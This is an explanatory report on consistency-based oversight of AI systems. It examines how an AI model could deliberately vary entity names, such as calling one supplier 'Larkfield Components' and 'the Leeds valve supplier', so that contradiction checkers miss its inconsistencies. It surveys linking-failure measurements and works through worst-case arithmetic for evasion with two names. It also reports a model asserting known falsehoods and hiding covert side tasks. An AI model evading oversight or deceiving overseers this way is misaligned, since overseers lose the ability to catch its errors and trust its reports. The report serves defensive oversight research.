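# Deliberate variation of entity names to evade consistency-based oversight of AI systems

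## What does consistency-based oversight check, and why do names matter to it?

Consistency-based oversight means judging an AI system by whether its answers to related questions can all be true together. It is useful when overseers cannot check an answer directly, for example because it concerns the future or because the system outperforms the people who would check it. They can still compare the system's answers with each other. A contradiction checker, which may be a simple program or another AI model, does this by flagging pairs of statements that cannot both be true.

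A consistency check can catch a contradiction only if the checker knows that the two statements are about the same thing. Language models refer to the same company or person in many different ways, and a model that deliberately varied the names it used might contradict itself without anyone noticing. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI systems do this. The concern rests instead on reasoning and on measurements of related failures.

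### Finding a mistake without knowing the answer

Suppose that before the 2026 football World Cup a forecasting model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. At least one of those numbers had to be wrong, since no team can win the tournament without surviving its group. Someone checking the forecasts could know this before the tournament was decided, but couldn't tell from the two numbers alone which one was wrong.

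Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this sort of reasoning into a general test. Let f be the model and x₁, …, xₙ some inputs, so that f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) are its answers. True answers exist, but the overseer does not have them. What the overseer does have is a pair of relations that a person can verify: P, which holds among the inputs, and Q, which must hold among the true answers whenever P holds among the inputs. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for every choice of inputs,

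P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

In the football case, P is the fact that winning the cup requires surviving the group, and Q is the requirement that the probability of winning the cup be no higher than the probability of surviving the group. A single set of inputs for which P holds and Q fails proves that the model has made a mistake somewhere. Passing proves much less, because a model whose answers all rest on the same false belief will pass every time. Still, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) argues that consistency is the only thing an evaluator can establish when no ground truth is available.

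A forecasting experiment by Fluri and colleagues illustrates the method, though the OpenAI models it tested, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, are now old. The researchers assembled 380 test items about future events, with 1,220 question variants in all, and checked whether the models' forecasts followed four rules. The probabilities of an event and of its negation should sum to one. Rewording a question should not change the forecast. A quantity that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, should not shrink in forecasts for later years. Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule, Pr(A | B) Pr(B) = Pr(B | A) Pr(A). The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted it as strong above 0.2. For an event and its negation, a violation is strong if the two probabilities sum to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

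| Rule | Test items | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When the researchers asked the models the identical question four times, they found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations seen under rewording. Some of the rewordings were mild, though. In one sample item, about banana exports, both versions contain the word "Cavendish", so even a crude checker could have matched them.

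A chess experiment in the same paper is closer to a change of name. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. The researchers took 200,000 such positions and had Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays above human level, evaluate each one in several orientations. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the evaluation moved by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. In one example that Fluri and colleagues give, a change of orientation shifted the player's winning chances by 69%. Searching for positions that cause failures, instead of sampling at random, found up to nine times as many.

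A board and its rotated copy describe the same position. The researchers knew the two belonged together because they had rotated the board themselves, and in the forecasting test they also knew which questions were rewordings of which. They therefore already knew that P held, and all the difficulty lay in Q.

### Consistency checks in 2025 and 2026

Forecasting remains the most developed use of consistency checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the original work to ten rules and measured violations of all of them by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's inconsistent probabilities. These scores correlated with forecasting accuracy, at above 0.9 for some rules, which is some reason to think that the checks measure more than whether a model's answers fit together.

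The evidence on how consistent newer models are is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on two consistency measures. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found plenty left to fix in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search. A second model that reconciled related forecasts cut consistency violations by 82 to 90% and improved accuracy. The results may differ partly because of the set-up. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compares the possible outcomes of a single event, while the GPT-5.1 forecaster answered each related question separately, which is closer to how an overseer would see a model's answers in practice.

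Other researchers use consistency to look for lies. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first pressure a model to say something false, then ask it neutral questions about the same point to find out what it believes. Asking a second model to judge whether the two answers agreed proved unreliable, so this judge instead maps each answer to a value of one fixed proposition, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}", and ordinary code compares the values. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automatic pipeline agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time. The fixed proposition settles in advance what both answers are about.

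The benchmark is now used routinely. Inspect Evals' *MASK* is a packaged version that evaluators can run once granted access to the dataset, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results on 904 prompts. Mythos 5.1 scored lower for honesty than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. In its written reasoning, the model identified a claim as false (for instance, that aliens built the pyramids) but then followed its instructions anyway, partly because it rated the harm as low.

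Consistency checks can also be applied to overseers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims along with their complements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one of the two is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error that can be detected without an answer key. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models' outputs agreed on were false, and the contradictions alone were enough to certify at least 11%. The remaining shared errors were what Gorbett and colleagues call flips, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A flip is consistent, so a contradiction check can't detect it. The gap between actual and detectable shared error is widest for models that have learned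 to answer complements consistently, which are also the ones an overseer would most like to use.

Consistency is also used in training. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label its own training data, searching for labels that it could predict well from one another and that contradicted one another as little as possible. The rules were simply that two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be right, and that if response A beats response B, then B does not beat A. They used a variant of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. An overlooked contradiction presumably does more harm in training, because the labels shape what the next model learns.

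Some checks work on free text. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) compares a model's answer with the reasoning that precedes it, without assessing correctness. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), AI agents and human annotators translate models' answers to moral questions into logical formulas, which are then compared in pairs. The translators have to decide when two phrases should get the same symbol. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists consistency checks among the methods for detecting deception, along with cross-examination, in which a reviewer questions a model over several turns to expose inconsistent answers.

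In most of these cases, the checker receives questions that have already been grouped as related. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which assumes that the relationships between events are supplied from outside. An overseer who reads a model's ordinary work has no list of related questions.

### Names and the things they name

In an invented example, an AI model reviews a manufacturing firm's purchases. In one place it writes that Larkfield Components passed its safety inspection in March, and elsewhere that the Leeds valve supplier has never had an inspection. Both names refer to the same company, which the firm's accounts also list as "vendor 4471".

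In the notation above, Q is easy to establish, because a company cannot have passed an inspection in March and also never have been inspected. P, that both statements are about the same company, is harder to establish, and without it there is no contradiction to find.

An *entity* is a particular thing that statements are about, such as a company, a document or an event. An *alias* is one of several names or descriptions for the same entity. For example, "Larkfield Components", "the Leeds valve supplier" and "vendor 4471" are aliases for one company. Two expressions *co-refer* when they refer to the same entity, and *linking* is deciding that they do. A *missed link* occurs when a checker treats co-referring expressions as separate entities, for example by counting Larkfield and the Leeds supplier as two companies. A *false merge* is the opposite error, treating two different entities as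 one.

Whether two names co-refer is a fact about the world, but linking them is a judgement about that fact, and software needs a policy for making it. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) describes how OWL, a language for recording facts so that programs can reason with them, does not assume that different names refer to different things. "Madame Curie" and "Maria Sklodowska-Curie" may be one person, and some databases give her a single code, such as Q7186 in Wikidata. Suppose the records give Ola's father as Jan in one entry and Marcin in another, along with the rule that a person has only one father. The reasoning program infers that Jan and Marcin are the same man instead of reporting a contradiction. That could be correct, or it could be a false merge that hides a mistake in the records. A program that assumes different names refer to different things would report a conflict here,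 but it would also treat Larkfield and the Leeds valve supplier as two companies.

Aliases are common even without any intent to deceive. *An Ontology Design Pattern for Role-Dependent Names* (Rayan, Shimizu and Hitzler, 2023) mentions organisations that have different legal names in different jurisdictions or change their names over time, as well as people who use fake names to falsify their identity. Finding several names for one supplier is therefore weak evidence of deception by itself.

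One name can also cover several things. *Epistemic Logic of Know-Who* (2020), a formal study of what it means to know who someone is, allows for both this and several names for one person. "Night Stalker" and "East Area Rapist" can name the same man, while "my mother" picks out different women depending on who is talking. Using one expression for different things at different points in an argument is called *equivocation*. If "Larkfield" meant the whole company in one answer and a single warehouse in the next, "Larkfield passed" and "Larkfield did not pass" could both be true. An alias can hide a real contradiction from a checker, whereas equivocation can create an apparent one or let a model explain away a real one by saying it meant something else.

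For aliases the natural remedy is *canonicalization*, which means replacing every alias of an entity with one fixed identifier before anyone compares the answers. In the Larkfield case the checker would then read that vendor 4471 passed in March and that vendor 4471 has never had an inspection. Fluri and colleagues tried a similar idea on whole questions by telling the model to rewrite each question in a standard form and answer that version. Strong violations under rewording rose from 12.5% to 14.4% for GPT-4 and from 30.8% to 37.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo, partly because the models did not produce the same standard form each time. The researchers thought they had probably just not found the right prompt, and newer models may well do better. But those models had no apparent incentive to make the rewriting fail, and an overseer who suspects evasion cannot assume the same of the model being checked,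 so it matters whether the model or the overseer replaces the aliases.

It is unclear from the Larkfield answers why the names differ. The model may not know that the two names refer to one company, or it may have copied the name on the invoice it was given. It may also know and have picked the second name because a checker would not connect it with the first. Today's models show at least some of the behaviour and abilities this would require. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes asserts what it recognises as false, and that it is among the most capable models the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Neither result involves changing names, and the false assertions were prompted by instructions. Whether a model could use names like these on purpose is therefore an open question. A more practical question is whether an overseer can design the checks so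 that the model would gain nothing by doing so.

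## How does a change of name hide a contradiction?

To check a model's ordinary work, such as the purchasing review that mentions both Larkfield Components and "the Leeds valve supplier", an overseer has to find related statements before comparing them. Software for this usually works in four stages. It extracts statements from the text (extraction), chooses which pairs to compare (pairing), decides whether the two statements in a pair concern the same thing (linking), and judges whether both can be true (judging). Some systems ask a language model to link and judge in a single question, but the model still has to do both.

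If nothing connects the two names, the Larkfield contradiction can disappear at any of these stages, for a somewhat different reason each time.

### Where the contradiction gets lost

Extraction turns running text into short statements that make sense alone. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to split Wikipedia passages into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information. From the purchasing review, an extractor would produce one statement that Larkfield Components passed a safety inspection in March and another that the Leeds valve supplier has never had an inspection. Both are faithful to the text, but neither includes whatever connected the two names in the original, perhaps an order confirmation with a Leeds address. The *CORE-KG* paper (2025), which presents a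 system for mapping human smuggling networks from legal documents, describes the same problem. A defendant introduced as "A.Y." may reappear as "the defendant" or "the driver", and unless the software links these mentions first, one person becomes several unconnected points on the map.

Extraction can also introduce aliases. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) built a detector for conflicting dates and periods in legal documents. It found all five conflicts planted in the documents they developed it on, but only one of four in a new set, and repeating the extraction gave the same result each time. They traced every miss to extraction. In one case the software never extracted the event, and in another it named the event in Dutch on one run and in English on the next. The test was very small, with only four conflicts, but the names varied without anyone trying to hide anything,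 and Zhyrko and colleagues concluded that inconsistent naming limits this kind of detection.

Pairing is necessary because n statements form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, a number that grows quickly. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for conflicting rules in organisations' policy documents. One local government's policies contained 1,755 clauses, which make about 1.5 million pairs. The system represents each clause as a list of numbers, with similar lists for clauses with similar meanings, and pairs each clause only with its 25 nearest neighbours. That leaves about 31,000 pairs, or 2% of the total, and the other 98% are never checked. In a short review the two Larkfield sentences would probably be paired, since both mention inspections. In a file covering hundreds of suppliers, each sentence might well have 25 closer neighbours, in which case the pair would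 be dropped.

Sami and colleagues tried two ways of matching differently worded clauses. The first put a sentence of context before each clause. This raised the share of planted contradictions that appeared in the top 20 search results from 74% to 98% in a university's regulations, but only from 80% to 81% in the local government's policies. The second had a language model write an imaginary clause contradicting the real one, then favoured clauses that resembled it. This raised the share in the local government's policies from 81% to 88%, with the largest gains where the contradicting clause used different vocabulary. It's less clear that the second method would help with Larkfield, because a model asked to contradict "Larkfield Components passed its inspection" would presumably write a sentence that uses the same name.

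An older system, described by Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008) in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, paired statements more strictly. It extracted statements from 117 million web pages, grouped them by subject and relation, and looked for contradictions only within each group. For example, every claim about where Mozart was born fell into one group. Under that rule, the system would never compare the Larkfield statements with each other.

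Suppose, though, that the pair does reach the linking stage. Ritter and colleagues point out that two statements can be consistent by themselves and contradict each other only once some background knowledge is added. In the Larkfield case, let a be Larkfield Components and b the Leeds valve supplier. The checker has

Passed(a), NeverInspected(b),

and the rule that nothing can both pass an inspection and never have had one. All of this can be true as long as a and b are different companies. The contradiction appears only with the further premise a = b. A checker that lacks this premise and reports no contradiction has therefore reasoned correctly from what it has. Making it better at logic won't help unless it also becomes better at finding out who the Leeds valve supplier is.

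The last stage, judging, inherits the mistake. Once the checker has taken the names to mean two companies, "compatible" is the right verdict. A similar error, taking one situation for two, accounts for most of the misses that Sami and colleagues report for GPT-5.1, which is no longer a leading model but was the most accurate judge they tested on the two sets of policies. The system missed 24 of the 100 contradictions planted in the local government's policies. Eight of these never reached GPT-5.1, and it rejected the other 16. The system also missed seven of the 50 in the university's regulations, and GPT-5.1 had rejected all seven. In most of these rejections, the model had wrongly judged that the two clauses governed different situations.

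The same experiment suggests that rewording makes contradictions harder to find. When the researchers planted a contradicting clause in a different document, they rewrote it in that document's vocabulary so that the two clauses would not share words. In the local government's policies, the judging models found 82 to 94% of the contradictions within a single document but only 55 to 59% of those across documents. The gap was smaller in the university's regulations, where they found 85 to 89% within a document and 74 to 83% across documents. Rewording can't explain the whole gap, because clauses in different documents also differ in context, which by itself makes them harder to match.

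An unlinked alias can also make a checker report a contradiction where there is none. If the model writes in one place that the firm buys all its valves from Larkfield Components, and in another that it buys them all from the Leeds supplier, a checker that doesn't link both names to the same company will treat the statements as conflicting. Missing synonyms caused 14% of the false alarms that Ritter and colleagues examined. Semnani and colleagues found that their system could mistake the Japanese album title "DoriMusu 1" and its English version "Dreams 1" for a disagreement. Changing the name of the thing a statement is about tends to hide contradictions, while changing a name given as the answer tends to create false ones.

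It can be hard to tell a real contradiction from a change of name. University of South Florida staff must report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form" under one policy and on the "Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form" under another. Sami and colleagues count this as a real contradiction, and it may be one. But if the university has only renamed its form, the policies agree and one is out of date.

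### Why the checker can't ignore the question of identity

Although linking fails easily, leaving it out and comparing every pair of statements would raise false alarms, because most statements that differ do not conflict. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, argue that two texts can contradict each other only if they refer to the same event. One of their test pairs gives the diameter of Pluto's moon as about 25 miles and that of the moon Titan as 5,100 kilometres. A program that does not check whether the two moons are the same would flag this pair as a contradiction.

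De Marneffe and colleagues added a filter to remove such pairs before the judging stage. It first checks whether the main verb of the shorter sentence has a counterpart in the longer one, then whether the two sentences share a topic. They tested it on a development set of 800 sentence pairs, about 80 of them contradictory. Precision, the share of flagged pairs that really were contradictions, rose from 55.10% to 61.90%. Recall, the share of real contradictions that the program flagged, fell from 32.93% to 31.71%. These percentages correspond to 27 correct flags out of 49 without the filter and 26 out of 42 with it. The filter thus removed six false alarms and one correct flag, which is a good result, though the sample is small. On new test data, the whole system's precision was only 23% and its recall 19%.

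Some pairs of unrelated events still got through the filter. In one, five Iraqi soldiers died on a Friday in a bombing near Beiji, and three died on a Saturday when gunmen attacked their convoy near Adhaim. The descriptions are similar, but such attacks were common enough at the time that a reader would assume there were two. By contrast, if one sentence puts President Kennedy's assassination in Texas and another puts his murder in Washington, they contradict each other, because he was killed only once. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to know how often such events happen, because the wording gives little help.

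People run into the same difficulty when they label examples by hand. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two sentences that report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but are unrelated if there were two boats. Each pair in a dataset needs one correct label, so the dataset's makers need a rule for when to assume that two sentences describe the same event. If they never assume it, the only contradictions left are between claims about everything of some kind. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event could be both.

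Bowman and colleagues avoided the choice by tying each set of sentences to one scene. They showed each worker the caption of a photograph and asked for three more captions, one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true, and one definitely false. A worker who read about a dog lying in the grass could then assume there was only one dog. The method produced 570,152 sentence pairs. In the pairs that other workers checked, individual labels agreed with the final label 89.0% of the time. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, expected the problem to return with more abstract material such as government documents. After some trial and error with the instructions, they were surprised to get almost the same agreement, 88.7%.

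These datasets became standard for training and testing contradiction checkers. But people wrote each pair of sentences to be about the same situation, so models mostly didn't have to work out whether the sentences referred to the same thing, much as in the forecasting tests of Fluri and colleagues. A model trained on such pairs gets plenty of practice at judging whether two statements conflict, but not much at linking different names to the same entity.

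When it is unclear whether two phrases refer to the same thing, researchers tend to decide by wording. De Marneffe and colleagues told annotators to treat compatible noun phrases as co-referring unless there was clear evidence against it. If one sentence mentions a woman who didn't want to watch a football match and another mentions a woman who did, they count as the same woman. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) quotes a similar rule from GLUE, a widely used benchmark of language understanding, under which two mentions co-refer if both sentences use the same noun phrase. Beltagy, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models*, wrote such a rule into software. "An ogre is snoring" and "An ogre is not snoring" conflict only if they describe the same ogre, and their program treats them as doing so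 because the word is the same. It can also use general knowledge of word meanings to connect an ogre with a monster.

An alias removes the shared words that would link two statements about the same entity. "Larkfield Components" and "the Leeds valve supplier" have no word in common, and no dictionary or thesaurus connects them. If any record shows that they are the same company, it is in the firm's accounts.

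Loosening the rule, so that less evidence is enough to treat two names as one, can also cause false alarms. Ritter and colleagues collected 8,844 pairs of statements from the web that looked contradictory, such as two birth years for John Smith, and checked them by hand. Only 110, or 1.2%, were real contradictions. Of the false alarms that their finished system still raised, 49% came from names shared by several people or things. All the systems that Semnani and colleagues tested in 2025 still frequently confused different things with the same name. To reduce this confusion, their own system can gather more context and write a short note on how two similarly named things differ. That is useful for separating things that share a name, but the Larkfield case requires linking different names for the same thing. Even with this feature, when the researchers ran the system on 700 facts sampled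 from Wikipedia, it flagged 44, and people could confirm only 23 of them.

Real contradictions are rare in most collections of text, so designers usually accept missing a few to avoid many false alarms. Sami and colleagues' results show this trade-off in a modern system. When GPT-5.1 read only the two clauses being compared, it correctly flagged 81 of the 100 contradictions planted in the local government's policies and raised 29 false alarms. When it also read five clauses on either side, false alarms fell to 5 and correct flags to 76. That is clearly an improvement for someone tidying up a policy manual, but an overseer who suspects evasion has more reason to worry about the five additional missed contradictions. Nobody had written those clauses to look unrelated, and a model that chose names for that purpose could make the checker dismiss many more real contradictions.

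### How many comparisons remain

Some arithmetic gives an idea of how much a missed link can cost. Suppose a model makes n statements about one company, spreads them evenly over k names, and the checker links none of the names. It then compares only statements that use the same name. Each name covers n/k statements, so the checker makes k × (n/k)(n/k − 1)/2 comparisons out of a possible n(n − 1)/2. As a share, this is

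(n/k − 1)/(n − 1).

If 12 statements are split evenly among three names, each name has four statements, which form six pairs. The checker then compares 18 of the 66 possible pairs, or 27%.

| Names used for 12 statements | Pairs still compared, out of 66 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 100% |
| 2 | 30 | 45% |
| 3 | 18 | 27% |
| 4 | 12 | 18% |
| 6 | 6 | 9% |

When statements are split evenly among k names, the share of pairs that the checker compares approaches 1/k as the number of statements grows. An uneven split leaves fewer pairs unchecked. If ten of 12 statements use one name and the other two names appear once each, the checker still compares 45 of the 66 pairs, or 68%.

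If the names vary for reasons unrelated to what the statements claim, for example because invoices use one name and emails another, the checker would on average compare about the same share of contradictory pairs as of all pairs. With three names, it could still catch up to roughly a quarter of the contradictions.

If a model deliberately puts incompatible statements under different names every time, the checker finds none of the contradictions, however many pairs it compares. Two names are enough to keep two incompatible accounts apart. For example, a model could make six statements about Larkfield Components that are consistent with it having passed the inspection, and six about the Leeds valve supplier that are consistent with it never having been inspected. The checker would compare the 30 pairs that share a name, nearly half of the total, and find them all consistent. An overseer who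 looked only at the number of comparisons would see nothing wrong. This is a worst case derived from the arithmetic, not a measurement.

A second calculation shows how linking limits the system as a whole. The figures are invented for illustration. Say that extraction captures both statements 95% of the time, pairing keeps the pair 95% of the time, linking recognises the company 35% of the time, and judging gives the right verdict 90% of the time. If each rate applies to the contradictions that survived the stages before it, the rates multiply:

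0.95 × 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.9 ≈ 0.28.

The checker finds 28% of the contradictions. With perfect linking it would find 81%, while perfecting the other three stages instead would raise the total to only 35%. For comparison, Sami and colleagues' system found 76 of the 100 contradictions planted in the local government's policies, with nobody trying to defeat it. Of the 100, 92 reached the judging stage, where GPT-5.1 accepted 76, or 83%.

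The 28% is probably too high for real evasion. A new name also makes the statements harder to pair, so the second 95% would fall. The 35% is an average over many names, some of them easy to link, and a model that could predict which names the checker would recognise could avoid those.

An overseer also can't count on a long record to expose the contradiction. If the checker had an independent 28% chance of catching each of ten contradictory pairs, it would catch at least one about 96% of the time. But if all ten pairs involve the same two names, detecting any of them depends on linking those names. A checker that decides only once whether Larkfield Components is the Leeds valve supplier, and gets it wrong, misses all ten. Its chance of catching anything therefore stays at about 35%, however many contradictions there are.

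This dependence on a single link also helps the overseer. With 12 statements split evenly over three names, the checker loses 48 comparisons, but two correct links recover all of them. If Larkfield Components is the Leeds valve supplier, and the Leeds valve supplier is vendor 4471, then Larkfield Components is vendor 4471. Checking a few names is far less work than checking every pair of statements, and the overseer can do it before looking for contradictions.

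## How often do checkers fail to link two names?

The last calculation assumed a linking rate of 35%. Measured rates run from about 5% to nearly 100%, depending on which names a test uses, what other information the checker has about them and the confidence required to link them. In most tests the names differ for innocent reasons, such as spelling or translation, but in a few, researchers changed the wording on purpose. None of the tests described here involves a model that picks its own names to avoid detection, and none covers the strongest models of late 2026.

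### Two names and nothing else

The simplest test gives a model two names and asks whether they belong to one person. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) built 601 such questions from Wikidata, a public database that records people's aliases, birth names, pseudonyms and nicknames. They kept only names with established spellings in both Latin script and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. For each true match, they also made a false one by pairing the person with someone else, almost always of the same occupation. For example, they paired Lady Gaga with Reese Witherspoon. They asked each question in three wordings and swapped the letters for yes and no, so that a fixed preference for "A" would not raise a model's score.

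With the questions in English, the five models did as follows:

| Model | Latin script: true matches affirmed | Latin script: false matches rejected | Devanagari: true matches affirmed | Devanagari: false matches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3% | 99.6% | 28.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 98.1% | 41.5% | 97.3% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 93.7% | 47.9% | 85.3% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 68.1% | 99.3% | 27.7% | 99.9% |
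| Sarvam-M 24B | 87.6% | 97.2% | 82.7% | 97.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B, the model the researchers studied most closely, did worse still when they asked in Marathi. It affirmed 35.1% of the true matches in Latin script and 8.5% in Devanagari, while still rejecting more than 99% of the false ones. In a second test, in Malayalam with 374 of the same people, it affirmed 5.3% of the true matches. A checker built on this model would miss most aliases, though it would almost never confuse two people.

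Gemma-2-2b makes the opposite mistake, affirming nearly every true match but also most of the false ones, so it would report many contradictions between statements about different people. It would look like the best linker of the five on a test with only true matches, but a program that always answered yes would score even higher on that test.

The trouble with Devanagari isn't just the letters. When Gopal and colleagues converted the names to Latin letters automatically, using five different schemes, Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably improve. The schemes had produced the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of the names. When the researchers put in the usual spelling instead, the model did as well as it had with Latin names. Familiarity therefore seems to matter, which would also explain why Sarvam-M, a model adapted to Indian languages, lost so little between scripts. (It comes from a slightly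 later version of Mistral-Small than the one tested, so the adaptation may not account for the whole difference.)

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the largest has 24 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do. Those models can presumably recognize far more aliases of people famous enough to be in Wikidata, but this would help much less with a supplier whose second name appears only in one firm's accounts.

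### Why a different threshold recovers most of the loss

Qwen2.5-7B could tell the names apart much better than its answers suggest. Before answering, a language model gives each possible answer a score. Gopal and colleagues subtracted the score for no from the score for yes to get a margin,

m = z(yes) − z(no),

and counted the answer as yes when m was above zero. A model can fail this test because its margins are no higher for true matches than for false ones, in which case it can't distinguish them. It can also fail because the margins are higher for true matches but nearly all fall below zero. Suppose every true match had a margin of −1 and every false match a margin of −4. The model would answer no every time, yet a threshold at −2.5 would sort all the pairs correctly.

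Qwen2.5-7B was close to this second situation. With Marathi questions and Devanagari names, a randomly chosen true match had a higher margin than a randomly chosen false match about 95% of the time. The researchers therefore added a constant to every margin. They chose the constant using 120 people and tested it on another 120, averaging each pair's margins over the different forms of the question. The model then affirmed 97 of 120 true matches, up from 7, and accepted 6 false matches, up from 1. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true matches affirmed and the share of false matches rejected, rose from 52.5%, close to chance, to 87.9%. With English questions, it rose from 63.3% to 90.4%.

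With English questions, Qwen2.5-7B oddly affirmed more true matches when the first name was in Latin script and the second in Devanagari (66.0%) than when both were in Latin (56.3%). A misplaced threshold also explains this result, because the change of script shifted the model's margins without making them better at separating true from false matches.

The threshold doesn't explain all of the loss, because the margins also separated the pairs slightly less well in Devanagari than in Latin script. The recovered ability may also come partly from comparing spellings. A simple program that compared only the spelling of the two names reached 93.3% balanced accuracy on the same 120 people, better than the corrected model. When Gopal and colleagues replaced the false matches with names more similar in spelling, the program's accuracy fell to 79.6%. A classifier that used Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity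 scored 90.8% on this harder version, so the model holds information beyond spelling, though some of that could be general familiarity with names.

An overseer with access to a checker's scores could make the same correction using a few hundred pairs with known answers. Gemma-2-2b would need a stricter threshold and Qwen2.5-7B a looser one, so the overseer would have to repeat this for each checker, and probably for each script and language.

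Loosening the threshold creates many more false merges when there are many names. A thousand names form 499,500 pairs, and nearly all of these pair two different entities. If the checker accepted 5% of them, as the corrected model did, it would make about 25,000 false merges, compared with about 4,000 at the original rate of 1 in 120. The real figures would probably be lower, since Gopal and colleagues chose people who were easy to confuse, but no overseer could handle anything close to 25,000. A threshold set on ordinary aliases might also fail on names that a model had chosen because they score low, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

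### Names with records attached

Checkers do far better when each name comes with other facts. Banks have to check their customers against lists of sanctioned people and companies, and they usually have a date of birth, nationality or identity number as well as a name. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) published 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, with labels based on the work of professional analysts. They scored each method out of 100 by F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. A rule-based program previously used for this work scored 91.3. GPT-4o scored 99.0, the highest in a group that included GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A 14-billion-parameter model that a bank could run on its own computers scored 98.2.

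Smith and colleagues conclude that performance at matching pairs of records is close to a practical ceiling. That seems right for records like these, but the scores make linking in general look easier than it is. More than three-quarters of the pairs are true matches, so a program that always answered yes would score 87.0. A third of the pairs are true matches that follow automatically from other matches. Most importantly, the test includes only pairs that an index found through a shared searchable feature, such as part of a name or a tax number. "Larkfield Components" and "the Leeds valve supplier" would have become a test pair only if their records had something else in common. Smith and colleagues also state that their test does not cover resistance to deliberate evasion.

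F1 can hide how often a checker misses true matches, the error that matters most to an overseer. The rule-based program missed only 0.6% of true matches, and its low F1 came from false merges. For example, it gave a near-maximum score of 0.98 to two men called Khalid Mehmood on a Pakistani list who had different fathers and identity numbers. The 14-billion-parameter model missed 0.7% of true matches with a plain prompt. Automatic tuning of the prompt raised its F1 from 97.8 to 98.2 but tripled the share of true matches it missed, to 2.1%. An overseer looking for hidden aliases might be better off with the plain prompt.

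*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) measured the matches lost before any model compares two records. Huyut took 1,200 people from the UK and EU sanctions lists, invented a bank customer for each, and split them into six groups of 200, with the names written a different way in each group. An ordinary name search then compared every customer with every Latin-script name on the lists. A second version added a search by embeddings, the lists of numbers that Sami and colleagues' CLASH system also uses to find similar clauses.

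| How the customer's name was written | Found by name search | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| As on the list | 100% | 100% |
| As an alias recorded on the list | 100% | 100% |
| Different word order, or a part left out | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Turkish version of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69.0% | 74.0% |

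The search found every recorded alias, even when it barely resembled the main name, because the list already contained it. The search did worst with spellings such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman", which are normal in Turkey but often missing from the lists. It missed 62 of the 200 people with such spellings, though nobody had tried to make their names hard to find, and embeddings recovered only ten of the 62. Later stages can't correct these misses, because analysts and models only review people who trigger an alert.

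Three recent open models, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.8-flash-next and Gemma-4-31b, then reviewed the alerts. Each received the customer's details, the full list entry and a written policy under which differences in spelling, transliteration or word order do not make a name different. They wrongly cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people. In the analysis Huyut had planned in advance, the models were about as safe as a simple rule that clears a customer only when the dates of birth conflict. But 21 of the invented customers had the wrong dates. When they were excluded, the simple rule missed nobody, and no model could be shown to have a miss rate within two percentage points of the rule's.

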